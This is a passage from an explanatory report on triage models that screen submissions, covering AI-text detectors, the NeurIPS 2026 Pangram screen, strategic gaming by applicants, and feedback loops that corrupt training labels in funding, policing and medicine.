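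A single detector trained on a mixture of all the versions flagged only 0.8 per cent of human abstracts. But it missed 33.8 per cent of the rewrites by Muse-Glimmer, the newest version, even though the detector's training data included some Muse-Glimmer rewrites. Training on every available rewrite, instead of one per paper, did not help, as the miss rate averaged 37.9 per cent and varied widely between training runs.

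The choice is less stark than these two results suggest. Nakajima and Mizuno also raised the thresholds of all 23 detectors so that together they flagged 1.1 per cent of human abstracts. The set then missed 16.4 per cent of the rewrites by Muse-Glimmer, the newest model, which is half the single detector's miss rate with almost the same number of false flags. The institution still has to build a new detector for each model release.

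Most institutions would buy a detector instead. Nakajima and Mizuno tested version 3.3.2 of Pangram, a commercial product that several publishers and conferences use. It wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts. The share of AI rewrites it missed ranged from 6.5 per cent for GPT-5 to 79.8 per cent for Muse-Glimmer. It missed 45 per cent of rewrites in the health sciences and 27 per cent in the social sciences.

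*Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) documents such a gap in an earlier version of Pangram. After OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, Pangram labelled only 34 per cent of that model's abstracts as AI-written or AI-assisted. It did much better after an update in May. Pangram had reported a detection rate of 99.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 at the time, and Ren and colleagues suggest that shorter texts or an unfamiliar prompt might explain the difference. The company has since replaced version 3.3.2 with Pangram 4, for which it claims a detection rate of 99.66 per cent and one false flag per 24,000 documents, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*. Those figures come from the company's own benchmarks, which can only include models that already exist.

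### The NeurIPS position papers

In 2026, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, used the detector Pangram 3.3.2 to reject papers. Its track for position papers, which argue for a view, required authors to write the text themselves and use AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. NeurIPS (2026) describes how its chairs handled the 969 submissions.

Pangram divides a paper into windows of text and reports the percentage it classifies as AI-generated. With its usual windows of 250 to 350 words, 273 papers scored 100 per cent. The chairs worried that Pangram might flag such a large window because of a few AI-written sentences, so they switched to windows of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring 90 per cent or more fell from 42.7 to 12.7 per cent.

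The chairs rejected 178 papers, 18.4 per cent of the total, without review and normally without appeal. Of these, 77 had scored at least 90 per cent. Another 79 had scored at least 80 per cent and had an author with another rejected paper or several solo submissions. The last 22 had scored at least 50 per cent, and their authors had denied using AI or declared nothing. They also asked for version histories showing that the ideas in a further 123 papers, which had scored between 80 and 90 per cent, predated the AI edits.

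There is good evidence that human papers rarely score this high. None of 159 papers from a similar conference in 2022, before ChatGPT, reached even 50 per cent with the usual windows. The evidence on permitted editing is weaker. The chairs had GPT-5.5 proofread and copy-edit ten passages, and Pangram flagged none of them, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of up to 26 per cent. The rule for undeclared use can also penalise honest authors. If Pangram wrongly gave a paper 60 per cent, an author who truthfully denied using AI would be rejected, while one who admitted some use would go on to review.

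The screen probably also missed many papers. Of ten papers that ChatGPT wrote for the chairs' tests, three scored below 90 per cent with the smaller windows. Nakajima and Mizuno's results for the same version of Pangram suggest that an author's chances of being caught also depended on which chatbot they used, although those results come from abstracts, which give a detector far less text than full papers do. The 178 rejected papers, like the proposals that ”la Caixa” screens out, have no reviewers' scores.

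### Adapting the detector to each batch

Ren and colleagues propose test-time adaptation, in which the detector learns from the unlabelled texts it is about to classify. The software uses this batch and a set of texts known to be human to train a classifier that accepts all the known human texts and as little of the batch as possible. Human texts in the batch pass because they resemble the known ones. Texts from a new language model resemble one another, so the classifier can separate them as a group even if each would be hard to recognise alone.

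In tests on sentences from scientific abstracts, an ordinary detector trained on text from Llama 3.3 caught 55 per cent of the text from another model, gpt-oss-120b. Adapted detectors did about as well on each new model as detectors trained on labelled examples from it. They also kept working when an AI agent wrote prompts to disguise the text. After three rounds, the adapted detector caught 99 per cent of the disguised sentences, compared with 49 per cent for the ordinary one.

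That detector's overall accuracy was 94.4 per cent on a balanced test, which implies that it also flagged about one in ten human sentences. Combining the results for all the sentences in a document should reduce the errors, but a conference could not reject papers using a detector that wrongly flagged anywhere near one in ten human-written papers. The method also needs a batch of documents, which a funder with an annual call has. A journal that receives manuscripts one by one would have to let them accumulate.

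Detectors also go out of date because human writing changes. To measure this without interference from AI text, Ren and colleagues trained detectors on abstracts from 2010 and tested them on later ones. The ordinary detector recognised 85.9 per cent of human sentences from 2010 but only 73.4 per cent of those from 2020. Liang's word-based method, trained on the same old text, estimated that 15.1 per cent of sentences from 2020 were AI-written, although ChatGPT was not released until two years later. Adaptation can handle this drift if the known examples are AI texts instead of human ones, but it then catches less AI text. Each form of adaptation relies on either human or AI writing staying the same, and both are changing. Recent writing that is certainly human is also now hard to obtain. No detector will work if AI and human writing become indistinguishable.

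### Who gets falsely flagged

The best-known finding about false flags comes from a 2023 study in which Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English test essays by Chinese students and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61 per cent of the Chinese students' essays and 5 per cent of the Americans'. Many detectors of the time looked for low perplexity, which means that a language model can easily predict each next word, and people with a limited vocabulary tend to write such text.

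Newer detectors do better on the same essays. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) found that the commercial detector Plagramme flagged 23 per cent of the Chinese students' essays and none of the Americans'. Plagramme's scores were almost unrelated to perplexity, so something else must explain the remaining gap. The paper found no consistent bias in Czech, possibly because learners' grammatical mistakes make their text harder to predict. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, found a significant gap only in texts under 300 words. Pangram says its detector flags none of the 91 essays. This is weak evidence because the essays have been public for years and, as Pangram itself warns, developers can easily train on published benchmarks.

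*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) used 135,389 academic texts by non-native writers, each in its original form and after professional editing by a native speaker. On the texts from before 2023, the false positive rates of 13 open detectors ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. Editing lowered the rate from 16.7 to 7.6 per cent for the detector MAGE and raised it from 25.2 to 31.6 per cent for Fast-DetectGPT, although people had written both versions. The study had no native writers for comparison, so it shows that detectors are sensitive to style but not that they are biased against non-native writers. A detector with a low false positive rate may still miss most AI text. Binoculars flagged almost none of these texts, but it typically caught only 2.5 per cent of AI rewrites in Nakajima and Mizuno's tests.

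### Cleaning the training set

A false flag does less harm when filtering old records than when screening new submissions, since nobody loses a grant when a filter drops a past proposal. But if the filter drops more proposals by non-native writers, the triage model has fewer of them to learn from. Filtering also makes the training set less like the proposals coming in. A triage model trained only on human-written proposals will still have to score machine-written ones, unless the institution can keep those out too.

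It isn't clear how much it helps to remove AI-written text from training data. The filter in *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) scores batches of training text by their variety of words, their share of rare phrases and how closely several small language models agree on the text's predictability. In a small trial, AI text in the training data caused no measurable loss of accuracy, so the filter had no loss to reverse. Removing more text than was machine-written risked doing harm.

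A detector trained on earlier models also removes most of their text but misses most of a newer model's. Suppose that people wrote 600 of 1,000 past submissions, older language models wrote 200 and a newly released model wrote 200. Suppose also that the detector catches 95 per cent of the older models' text and 4 per cent of the new model's, roughly as in Nakajima and Mizuno's tests, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the human text. Removing the flagged submissions leaves 594 from people, 10 from the older models and 192 from the new one. The new model's share of the training set has risen from 20 to 24 per cent, but the institution may believe that the set is now almost entirely human-written.

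Waiting to filter submissions would help, because a detector can learn to recognise a new model once examples are available. Ren and colleagues found that Pangram took about two months to catch up with GPT-5.4. A funder that retrains its sorting system once a year could use this year's detector to filter AI-written proposals out of last year's. An institution that retrains every few weeks would have to use the newest submissions before its detector had caught up, or leave them out and train on older ones that no longer reflect what it receives.

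## How submitters adapt to the model

Even a perfect detector of AI writing would not stop people from writing to raise their scores. Applicants tailored their proposals to whatever seemed to win long before chatbots existed, and they can still do it by hand. Strategic classification is the theory of classifying people who change their features, with some effort or expense, to get a better decision. An institution can use it to work out which submitters will rewrite, how much they will change and where to set its threshold.

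### The rule and the reply

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the formulation of the problem that most later work builds on. It begins with a school that finds that children from homes with many books tend to do well. If the school selects pupils on that basis, parents can fill the attic with books that nobody reads, and the number of books stops predicting how well a child will do.

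The game has two moves. The institution publishes a rule *f*, which gives every possible set of features either +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Each submitter, starting from features *x*, then moves to the features that maximise benefit minus cost:

Δ(*x*) = argmax over *y* of [*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*)],

where *c*(*x*, *y*) is the cost of changing *x* into *y*, and staying put costs nothing. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection on this scale. A submitter whom the rule would reject therefore moves to the cheapest acceptable *y* if that costs less than 2, and otherwise stays put. Submitters who already qualify have no reason to move.

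The institution wants to judge people on their original features, so it looks for the rule whose decisions after people have changed their features in response, *f*(Δ(*x*)), most often match the true quality, *h*(*x*). Ordinary training finds the rule that would have worked best on past submissions, as if nobody would react to it.

Institutions often keep their rules secret. Hardt and colleagues think this is unreliable, because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from the decisions.

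Finding the best rule can be hard even with full knowledge of the costs. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for cases where the cost of a move depends in a simple way on its start and end points, as with buying books. They prove that for general costs, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this result to locally best rules, which no small change would improve. These are worst-case results, and a more basic problem for most institutions is that they don't know what it costs people to change their submissions. A rough estimate may be enough, since Hardt and colleagues' method beat a standard classifier on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network even when there was only a little gaming and the assumed costs were partly wrong.

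### When rewriting becomes cheap

Suppose a funder's model scores how well each proposal presents its methods, from 0 to 10. A thousand proposals are spread evenly over the scale, and the strong ones are the 400 that would score above 6 without any tailoring. Submitters will rewrite a proposal to raise its score by up to 2 points, because a larger increase would take more effort than acceptance is worth to them. If the funder sets its threshold at 6, it accepts every proposal that starts above 4, including 200 weak ones. If it moves the threshold to 8, it accepts only those that start above 6, which are exactly the strong proposals.

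The table shows what happens as rewriting gets cheaper.

| Cost per point | Points worth climbing | Best threshold | Strong proposals that need rewriting | Weak proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2 | 8 | 200 of 400 | 0 of 600 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 10 | 400 of 400 | 0 of 600 |
| 0.40 | 5 | 10 | 400 of 400 | 100 of 600 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 10 | 400 of 400 | 400 of 600 |

As the cost of rewriting falls to 0.50 per point, the funder loses no accuracy because it can keep raising the threshold, but strong applicants spend more on rewriting. At a cost of 1.00, 200 of them raise their scores by one point on average and spend 200 in total. At 0.50, all 400 raise their scores by two points on average and spend 400, twice as much. Strong applicants who don't rewrite, perhaps because they don't know the rule or think tailoring is dishonest, do worse still. The funder rejects half of the strong proposals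 that haven't been rewritten at a threshold of 8, and nearly all of them at 10.

Below 0.50, the scale doesn't go high enough for the funder. At 0.25, the funder makes 400 mistakes, as many as if it rejected everyone. At 0.20 or less, every submitter can reach the top of the scale, so the score no longer distinguishes between them.

No model that reads only the text, however sophisticated, would help in this extreme case. If submitters can turn any text into any other for less than 2, the best-response formula implies that a rule that accepts even one text will accept everyone, because they will all submit something like it. The institution can then only accept everyone or reject everyone.

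Language models have moved written applications closer to this extreme, but not all the way. Submitters rarely know exactly which text would be accepted, and some content is still hard to fake. For example, a bug report can include a working demonstration of the flaw, which the maintainers can run. A chatbot can invent preliminary results for a grant proposal in seconds, but an applicant who includes them risks being caught. How much that risk deters applicants depends on how often the institution checks.

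### Gaming and improvement

Submitters can raise their scores by improving the work they describe or by gaming, which changes only the text. Suppose a chatbot tells an applicant that the proposed experiment lacks a control group. The applicant could redesign the experiment to include one, or could add a sentence about controls with no plan to run them. The proposal may read the same in both cases, so a model that reads only the text would have to give it the same score.

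A researcher with a good project and poor English can use a chatbot to explain the project clearly. This rewriting doesn't fit well as either gaming or improvement, because it makes the score more accurate without changing the project. The basic model treats it as gaming because it takes the original features as the best guide to quality.

Whether adaptation harms an institution therefore depends on what its model rewards and which changes are easiest. AI tools make both kinds of change easier, though not always at the same time. At curl, they made it easy to write up nonexistent flaws about a year before they made it easy to find real ones. A triage model that rewards reproducible flaws instead of tidy reports gives people a reason to look for flaws rather than make the easier change.

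### Who pays for a higher threshold

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli et al., 2018) defines the social burden as the cost that qualified people must bear to be accepted. It proves that when an institution raises its threshold to counter gaming, any gain to the institution comes with a heavier social burden. In the example above, moving the threshold from 6 to 8 prevents 200 mistakes but raises the strong applicants' total cost by 200. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) offers a training method that lets an institution trade some accuracy for a lower burden.

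The burden is also uneven if rewriting takes some people less effort than others. Suppose that raising a score takes half of the applicants 0.50 units of effort per point, perhaps because they have a grants office, and takes the rest 1.00. With a threshold of 8, the funder accepts 100 weak proposals from the advantaged group, and with a threshold of 10 it rejects 100 strong ones from the other group. Any threshold in between produces some of both mistakes. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2019), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, show that this is a general problem when the effort required differs between groups.

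A free chatbot that gives everyone the lower cost can still leave applicants worse off. Suppose the funder had set its threshold at 8 because, like ”la Caixa”, it would rather review a weak proposal than lose a good one. At first the disadvantaged applicants gain, since they can now climb as far as the others. But the funder can then raise its threshold to 10 and make no mistakes. For a disadvantaged applicant who starts at 7, the cost rises from 1.00 for climbing one point to 1.50 for climbing three. The funder gains from the higher threshold, but no applicant in either group is better off than before the chatbot, and most strong applicants are worse off. Hu and colleagues prove that subsidising the disadvantaged group's costs can make both groups worse off.

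If raising a score keeps getting easier, every submitter can reach the top of the scale. The gap between the groups then closes, but only because the score no longer distinguishes between submissions.

### Paying people to fool an app in Nairobi

These results assume that people know the rule and respond to it sensibly. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested how people actually respond. They recruited 1,557 adults in Nairobi and installed an app on their smartphones to record more than 1,000 measures of phone use, such as the number of texts sent. Many Kenyan lenders use similar data to decide who gets a small loan. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making real loans, so they paid participants according to what the app predicted about them.

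The experiment ran in weekly rounds. In some weeks, participants had no reason to change their behaviour. In others, the app paid them to change one behaviour, for example with a few shillings for each text sent in the evening. This let the researchers estimate how hard each behaviour is to change. In the last phase, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it classified the participant as, for example, a high earner. Some participants knew only which trait the app was predicting. Others also saw the exact formula and could try out different numbers in a calculator.

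Björkegren and colleagues assume that the cost of changing a behaviour rises with the square of the change. A person who earns β for each unit of a behaviour with cost parameter *c* therefore changes it by β/*c*. They estimate that a reward of one US cent per unit leads a person to send about 29 more texts a week but make only about two more outgoing calls. The person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change behaviour as the person at the 10th, and those who described themselves as good with technology found it 9 per cent easier than others.

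Gaming makes predictions less accurate mainly because of these differences between people. If everyone sent 29 extra texts, the rule could subtract 29 and predict as well as before. When some people send many extra texts and others hardly any, a high count may indicate either the characteristic the institution cares about or a talent for gaming. Gaming can even improve prediction if the people who find it easiest are the ones the institution wants, as with tailored letters on Freelancer.com before ChatGPT.

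The researchers compared an ordinary rule, fitted to behaviour in the unpaid weeks, with a manipulation-aware rule, fitted to minimise the error they expected after people had responded to it. For predicting income, the manipulation-aware rule put almost three-quarters less weight on outgoing texts than the ordinary rule did, but kept most of the weight on outgoing calls, which are harder to change. The table shows the typical gap between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them, across all the characteristics it predicted.

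| | Ordinary rule | Manipulation-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid weeks | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Paid, formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Paid, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Designing the rule to anticipate manipulation made it slightly worse when nobody had a reason to manipulate, but reduced its error by 11 per cent when everyone could see the formula. Some participants had practice because they had previously been paid to change the same behaviours. Björkegren and colleagues excluded them in a 2026 appendix and found almost the same gap.

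This is good evidence that the approach works in practice, but the gain is modest and the predictions were poor to begin with. Phone use explained less than 3 per cent of the differences in income, and the errors were about as large as the average payment. For income alone, the difference between the two rules could easily be due to chance. The researchers' model also overestimated gaming. It predicted that the ordinary rule would have an error of $7.78 once disclosed, but the actual error was $4.64.

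Keeping the formula secret worked better than theorists might expect. Participants who did not know it changed the rewarded behaviours in the wrong direction more often than the right one. When participants knew the formula, about three-quarters of the estimated changes were in the right direction, although most were too small to distinguish from chance.

Applying this method to a model that reads proposals would be harder. The rules in Kenya used at most three behaviours each, but a language model has far too many features for anyone to measure how hard each one is to change. A funder could have current chatbots rewrite old proposals to score well and measure how far the scores move. But the estimate would go out of date when better chatbots appeared, just as detectors do. Dropping every feature that is easy to change is simpler, but it discards useful information. In Björkegren and colleagues'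 simulations, it did worse than giving those features less weight.

### Advice from chatbots

The participants in Nairobi had to guess the formula themselves, but many applicants now ask a chatbot. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, simulated this with 1,000 applicants in each of five settings, using profiles from real datasets. A simple scoring rule decided who qualified. The researchers gave GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 a description of the task and the applicant's profile, but not the rule. The models then advised the applicant how to divide effort between features such as education and previous salary. Xie and colleagues compared the results with a theoretical best response by applicants who know the rule. The table shows the average increase in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

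| Setting | Theory | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.312 |
| Law school | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.179 |
| Personal income | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Loans | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

The chatbots raised the average score in every setting without seeing the rule. They sometimes did better than the theoretical response. This can happen because the theory uses an approximation of the rule, and because the chatbots sometimes recommended more effort than the reward justified. Xie and colleagues conclude that the theory is a reasonable stand-in for applicants who follow a chatbot's advice, which fits the results in four of the settings but not in loans.

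GPT-5's advice fell short on loans because the scoring rule barely rewarded it. GPT-5 mainly advised people to reduce their debts, use less of their available credit and earn more, as a human adviser might well have done. The rule happened to reward having more real estate loans, so the theoretical applicants put most of their effort into that. Their scores rose by 0.095 but their true creditworthiness rose by only 0.001, so almost all of the gain came from gaming. The researchers measured true creditworthiness with the same rule, counting only changes in income and debt.

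Generic chatbot advice therefore works best when a rule rewards what a sensible person would expect it to reward. Such advice is less likely to reveal a model's accidental quirks, although a submitter who can score many drafts and keep the best one may find them by trial and error. Keeping the rule secret may protect an institution less than it did in Nairobi. But the two studies aren't directly comparable, because it is easier to guess that a law school wants high test scores than which phone habits suggest a high income. All three chatbots are now more than a year old, and none was used to rewrite text, which is what applicants mostly use chatbots for.

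The simulation gives only limited evidence on whether AI help widens gaps between groups. Xie and colleagues compared score gains between age groups, or between the sexes for law school, and found no sign that chatbots made the differences worse than the theory predicts. Their test was lenient, because only one of the three chatbots had to come close to the theory in each comparison. In hiring, GPT-4o's advice produced a gap of 0.078 between age groups, while the theory predicted 0.015. In the income setting, all three chatbots produced smaller gaps than the theory predicted.

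The simulation also assumes that everyone asks a chatbot and follows its advice. On Freelancer.com, the AI tool narrowed the differences between workers' letters, but only for those whose membership plan included it. Cheap AI help probably reduces the advantage of people who write well and puts people who can't or won't use it at a new disadvantage. Nobody has measured which effect is larger among people whose submissions a triage model sorts.

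### Yearly retraining and instant redrafting

In the basic game, the institution moves once and submitters reply. Real institutions retrain their models and submitters keep learning, so the outcome also depends on who adapts faster. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that the slower side becomes the leader. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers have time to find emails that get past it, so its designers should plan for that response. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers need emails that will still get through after the filter has adjusted.

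Zrnic and colleagues prove that in one standard setting, where a common type of statistical model predicts a fixed quality and submitters want the highest possible score, both sides do better when the submitters lead. An institution could let them lead by retraining its model faster than they adapt. A large online platform could do this, but a funder could not if its applicants can redraft in minutes and its reviewers need months to produce new labels.

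A funder that retrains once a year is therefore the leader, whether it wants to be or not. How quickly applicants respond to its model depends on how fast they can learn what works and how fast they can write. An applicant to an annual call has only one decision a year to learn from. Consultants who handle many applications learn faster. If ”la Caixa” gives the public access to its screening algorithm, as it plans to, applicants could learn almost as fast as they can redraft.

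Ordinary retraining fits the model to last year's submissions as though next year's applicants will write the same way, so the model's operator loses the advantage of moving first. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in *Performative Prediction* that even when a model is the best fit to the data its use produces, a different model can make fewer errors once people have responded to that one.

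The funder in the earlier example can end up in this position. Suppose raising a score by one point takes one unit of effort, the threshold starts at 6 and reviewers judge every proposal correctly. In the first year, 200 weak applicants who start between 4 and 6 rewrite until they score exactly 6. The funder finds a cluster of weak proposals at that score and retrains, which moves the threshold just above it. The next year's applicants rewrite to reach the new threshold, so the cluster moves up too. This continues until the threshold reaches about 7. The cluster then contains as many strong proposals as weak ones, so rejecting it would no longer reduce mistakes. The funder stops there and accepts about 100 weak proposals every year, although a threshold of 8 would keep them all out.

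Repeated retraining can also make a model worse. Björkegren and colleagues used the costs they had measured in Nairobi to simulate repeated retraining of their ordinary rule. After about four rounds, it performed almost as well as the manipulation-aware rule, but then its errors grew. For predicting intelligence, it ended up less accurate than it would have been without any retraining. A funder that retrains after each annual call would need about four years to reach the best point, and its applicants would have changed chatbots several times by then.

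## Where the training labels come from

A triage model can distort its own training data even if submitters never react to it, because it also affects the labels. The submissions it flags may go unjudged, and reviewers may defer to its scores. Some developers train new models on an old model's predictions, and some reviewers let a chatbot judge for them.

### Submissions that nobody judges

An institution usually finds out how good a submission was only if it let the submission through. A bank sees repayments only on the loans it grants, and a funder gets reviewers' scores only for the proposals it sends to review. Researchers call this selective labels.

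Suppose a funder starts to receive 50 proposals a year for projects that reanalyse public data instead of running experiments, and 20 of them are strong. Its model's training data includes no successful projects of this kind, so the model cannot distinguish strong proposals from weak ones and flags 40 of them. The funder rejects those 40 unread. Reviewers read the other ten and find that four are strong. The next training set depends on what the funder does with the unread proposals.

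| Treatment of the 40 unread proposals | New-style proposals in the training set | Labelled strong |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 10 | 4 (40%) |
| Count them as weak | 50 | 4 (8%) |

If the funder counts unread proposals as weak, the retrained model learns that new-style proposals almost never succeed. It might then flag 45 of the next 50. Reviewers would read the other five and find two strong ones, and the recorded share of strong proposals over two years would fall to 6 per cent, although the true share is still 40 per cent. Every flag would also look correct in the records, because an unread proposal can only be labelled weak. ”la Caixa” plans to count its screened-out proposals as weak, though two experts look at each one first.

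Leaving the unread proposals out of the training data is better, but ten examples is a small sample. Even if the model had picked those ten at random, reviewers would find two or fewer strong ones about one time in seven. In practice, the model would probably pick the ten that most resemble past winners, which makes them a poor guide to the rest.

Hospitals face the same problem with laboratory tests. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulates software that advises clinicians to skip a test when it can predict the result with high confidence. If clinicians always comply, the skipped tests produce no results to check the predictions against. Real clinicians override some alerts, but often for reasons that the hospital's records don't contain, so the tests they order anyway are not typical of the ones they skip. The proposals that reviewers reinstate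 at ”la Caixa” are also unrepresentative, because the reviewers chose them for looking better than the rest.

### Patrols that follow their own records

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models how far such a loop can go. In the model, one police officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the software draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, the software adds another ball of the same colour. The neighbourhood with more recorded crime is therefore more likely to be patrolled, and new crimes are recorded only where the officer patrols.

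Even if crime is equally common in A and B, the share of patrols sent to A settles at a random level, with probabilities that depend on the balls in the urn at the start. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. If an officer finds crime on 10 per cent of visits to A and 11 per cent of visits to B, a fair split would send 52 per cent of patrols to B, but all patrols eventually go to B in the urn model.

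When the rates are this close, B's lead grows so slowly that, ignoring chance, an urn that starts even would need billions of recorded crimes before it sent nine in ten patrols to B. In a real town, early luck would matter far more than this slow growth. The runaway is faster when the rates differ more. In simulations based on data from Oakland, California, 57 per cent of patrols should have gone to the busier of two neighbourhoods, but within 1,000 days the urn was sending all of them there.

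One version of the correction discards a fraction of each place's records equal to that place's share of patrols. Let *a* be the share that goes to A, and let λ_A and λ_B be the chances of finding a crime on a visit to each place. Records arrive from A at the rate *a*λ_A and from B at the rate (1 − *a*)λ_B. If the software keeps a record from A with probability 1 − *a* and one from B with probability *a*, the rates become *a*(1 − *a*)λ_A and *a*(1 − *a*)λ_B, which are in the same ratio as λ_A and λ_B. When 90 per cent of patrols go to A, the software discards 90 per cent of the records from A and 10 per cent of those from B. Another version keeps every record but weights it in inverse proportion to the chance of collecting it.

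With this change, the simulated urn came close to the right split. The same filter worked in simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing program, although the predictions remained noisy. Adding crimes that residents report, wherever the police are, reduced the error but did not remove it. Ensign and colleagues assume that both the police and residents record crime in proportion to its true rate, and acknowledge that the correction may fail otherwise.

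The urn model counts crimes without dividing by the number of patrols, so a neighbourhood that no one patrols looks safe. A triage model instead estimates what share of similar submissions were good, so it avoids this error if the funder trains it only on reviewed proposals. If the funder also labels unread proposals as weak, the error returns, because missing information is counted as a bad result.

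The correction also requires every submission to have some chance of a full reading. In the urn model, there is always some chance of visiting either neighbourhood, but a funder with a fixed threshold never reads the proposals it flags, so it has no labels from them to reweight. It would have to review some flagged proposals at random.

### Reviewers who see the score

Having a person review every submission fills the gaps in the labels, but it does not make the labels independent of the model. Suppose the model flags 100 proposals as weak, and reviewers working without it would call 20 of them strong. If the reviewers see the flags and defer to the model on half of those 20, the records will show 90 correct flags instead of 80. Ten strong proposals then enter the training data labeled as weak, and the model appears to have improved.

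The most detailed work on this problem comes from medicine. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, using records of about 31,000 stays at a Boston hospital. In their scenario, the model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, the doctors trust it and switch to palliative care, and the patient dies, so the record appears to confirm the prediction. In the simulation, each false positive changes a "survived" label to "died" with a probability that represents how much doctors trust the model.

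The table shows how the false positive rate, here the share of survivors the model predicted would die, changed when the doctors always trusted the model. The second rate in each case is the rate when a statistical test detected the loop.

| Starting rate | Model first trained on 100 patients | Model first trained on 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25.4% after 40 new patients | 5.1% after 440 new patients |
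| 10% | 26.5% after 40 new patients | 10.0% after 60 new patients |
| 20% | 45.6% after 30 new patients | 19.2% after 20 new patients |

A large stock of clean labels clearly slows the damage. This does not show that the larger models were safe, since two of them had received data from only a few dozen new patients. Over two decades of simulated yearly updates, the feedback loop did enough harm to reverse the usual advice about retraining. A model that the researchers updated every year did much better without the loop than one they trained on data up to 1997 and then left alone, but the older model did better when the loop was present.

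AUC, a common performance measure, can fail to show the problem. In one test, it was the probability that the model ranked a random patient who died above a random survivor. It stayed stable while the false positive rate kept rising, because the model still ranked patients in roughly the right order but flagged more of them over time. A funder that checked only how well its model ranked proposals could miss the same change.

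A second paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), looked for ways to slow the process. The threshold that gave the best results at the start had a false positive rate of 19 per cent, but a stricter one, with a rate of 9 per cent, gave a better model after the first few years. Simple models deteriorated less than large ones, which fit wrong labels more closely. Frequent updates did little extra harm if each new version also trained on all the old data, but more if the old data was dropped. Old labels therefore limit the harm from a model's recent mistakes, but they can mislead the model when submissions are changing. At curl, labels from 2025 would have been badly misleading by the spring of 2026.

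Human corrections helped more than the number of errors they removed would suggest. One simulated model started with a false positive rate of 20 per cent, and people corrected a random half of its errors. It deteriorated less than a model that started at 10 per cent and got no corrections. A stricter threshold removes only borderline errors, whereas random corrections also catch some of the errors the model is most confident about.

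Finding the bad labels afterwards is difficult. On a set of credit records, the three methods that Adam and colleagues tested found them no more often than chance. Discarding every case the model had flagged worked best on the hospital data, but a funder that did this would learn nothing from the proposals it flags. A hidden trial cannot reveal the problem either, because nobody sees the model's output. The 2022 trial at ”la Caixa” could therefore measure the screen's mistakes but not their effect on later labels.

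These results describe a worst case, in which doctors nearly always obey and a wrong prediction is fatal. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) followed 100 alerts at St Michael's Hospital in Toronto from a model that warns of patients getting worse. Clinicians had already expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. The researchers estimate that the affected labels would change the model's AUC by less than 2 per cent at any one retraining, although the changes would add up.

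That hospital's labels go wrong in the opposite direction. When an alert leads to treatment that saves the patient, the record shows an alert with no bad outcome, so the correct prediction looks false. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) shows that a model replacing a score that already guides treatment can be miscalibrated for this reason. In a simulation based on 130,000 intensive-care admissions, a model's specificity, the share of survivors it correctly identifies, fell by 9 to 39 per cent after retraining, according to HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* (2023). A model that flags weak proposals is more likely to be falsely confirmed, because a flag never makes a proposal better.

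It is less certain how far reviewers defer to a triage model. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), people labelling tweets corrected many of the labels that software suggested. Reviewers at ”la Caixa” overruled about a third of the flags, but they may have deferred to the model on others. Measuring deference would require comparing reviewers' judgments of the same proposals with and without the flag.

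### Models that label their own data

An institution short of labels can train its next model on its current model's predictions, which researchers call pseudo-labels. Security companies have a strong reason to try this, because new malicious software appears faster than analysts can examine it.

DroidEvolver, a detector of malicious Android apps, was an early attempt to update a model using pseudo-labels, which are the model's own predictions. In 2021, Zeliang Kan and colleagues re-evaluated it after removing flaws in the original evaluation. They found that its performance fell quickly because it kept training on its own wrong labels. They still thought the approach was promising if updates used only reliable pseudo-labels.

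Later systems have done better by being more selective. *MORPH* (2024) combines pseudo-labels with some labels from human analysts. *ADAPT* (2025) reports consistent improvements over earlier pseudo-label methods. In *LFreeDA* (2025), a detector for Windows, 79.8 per cent of the first pseudo-labels were correct. The system then dropped predictions that were not confident or looked unusual for their class, which improved the accuracy of the remaining labels by 8.4 per cent. It also kept its original training data, whose labels were known to be correct.

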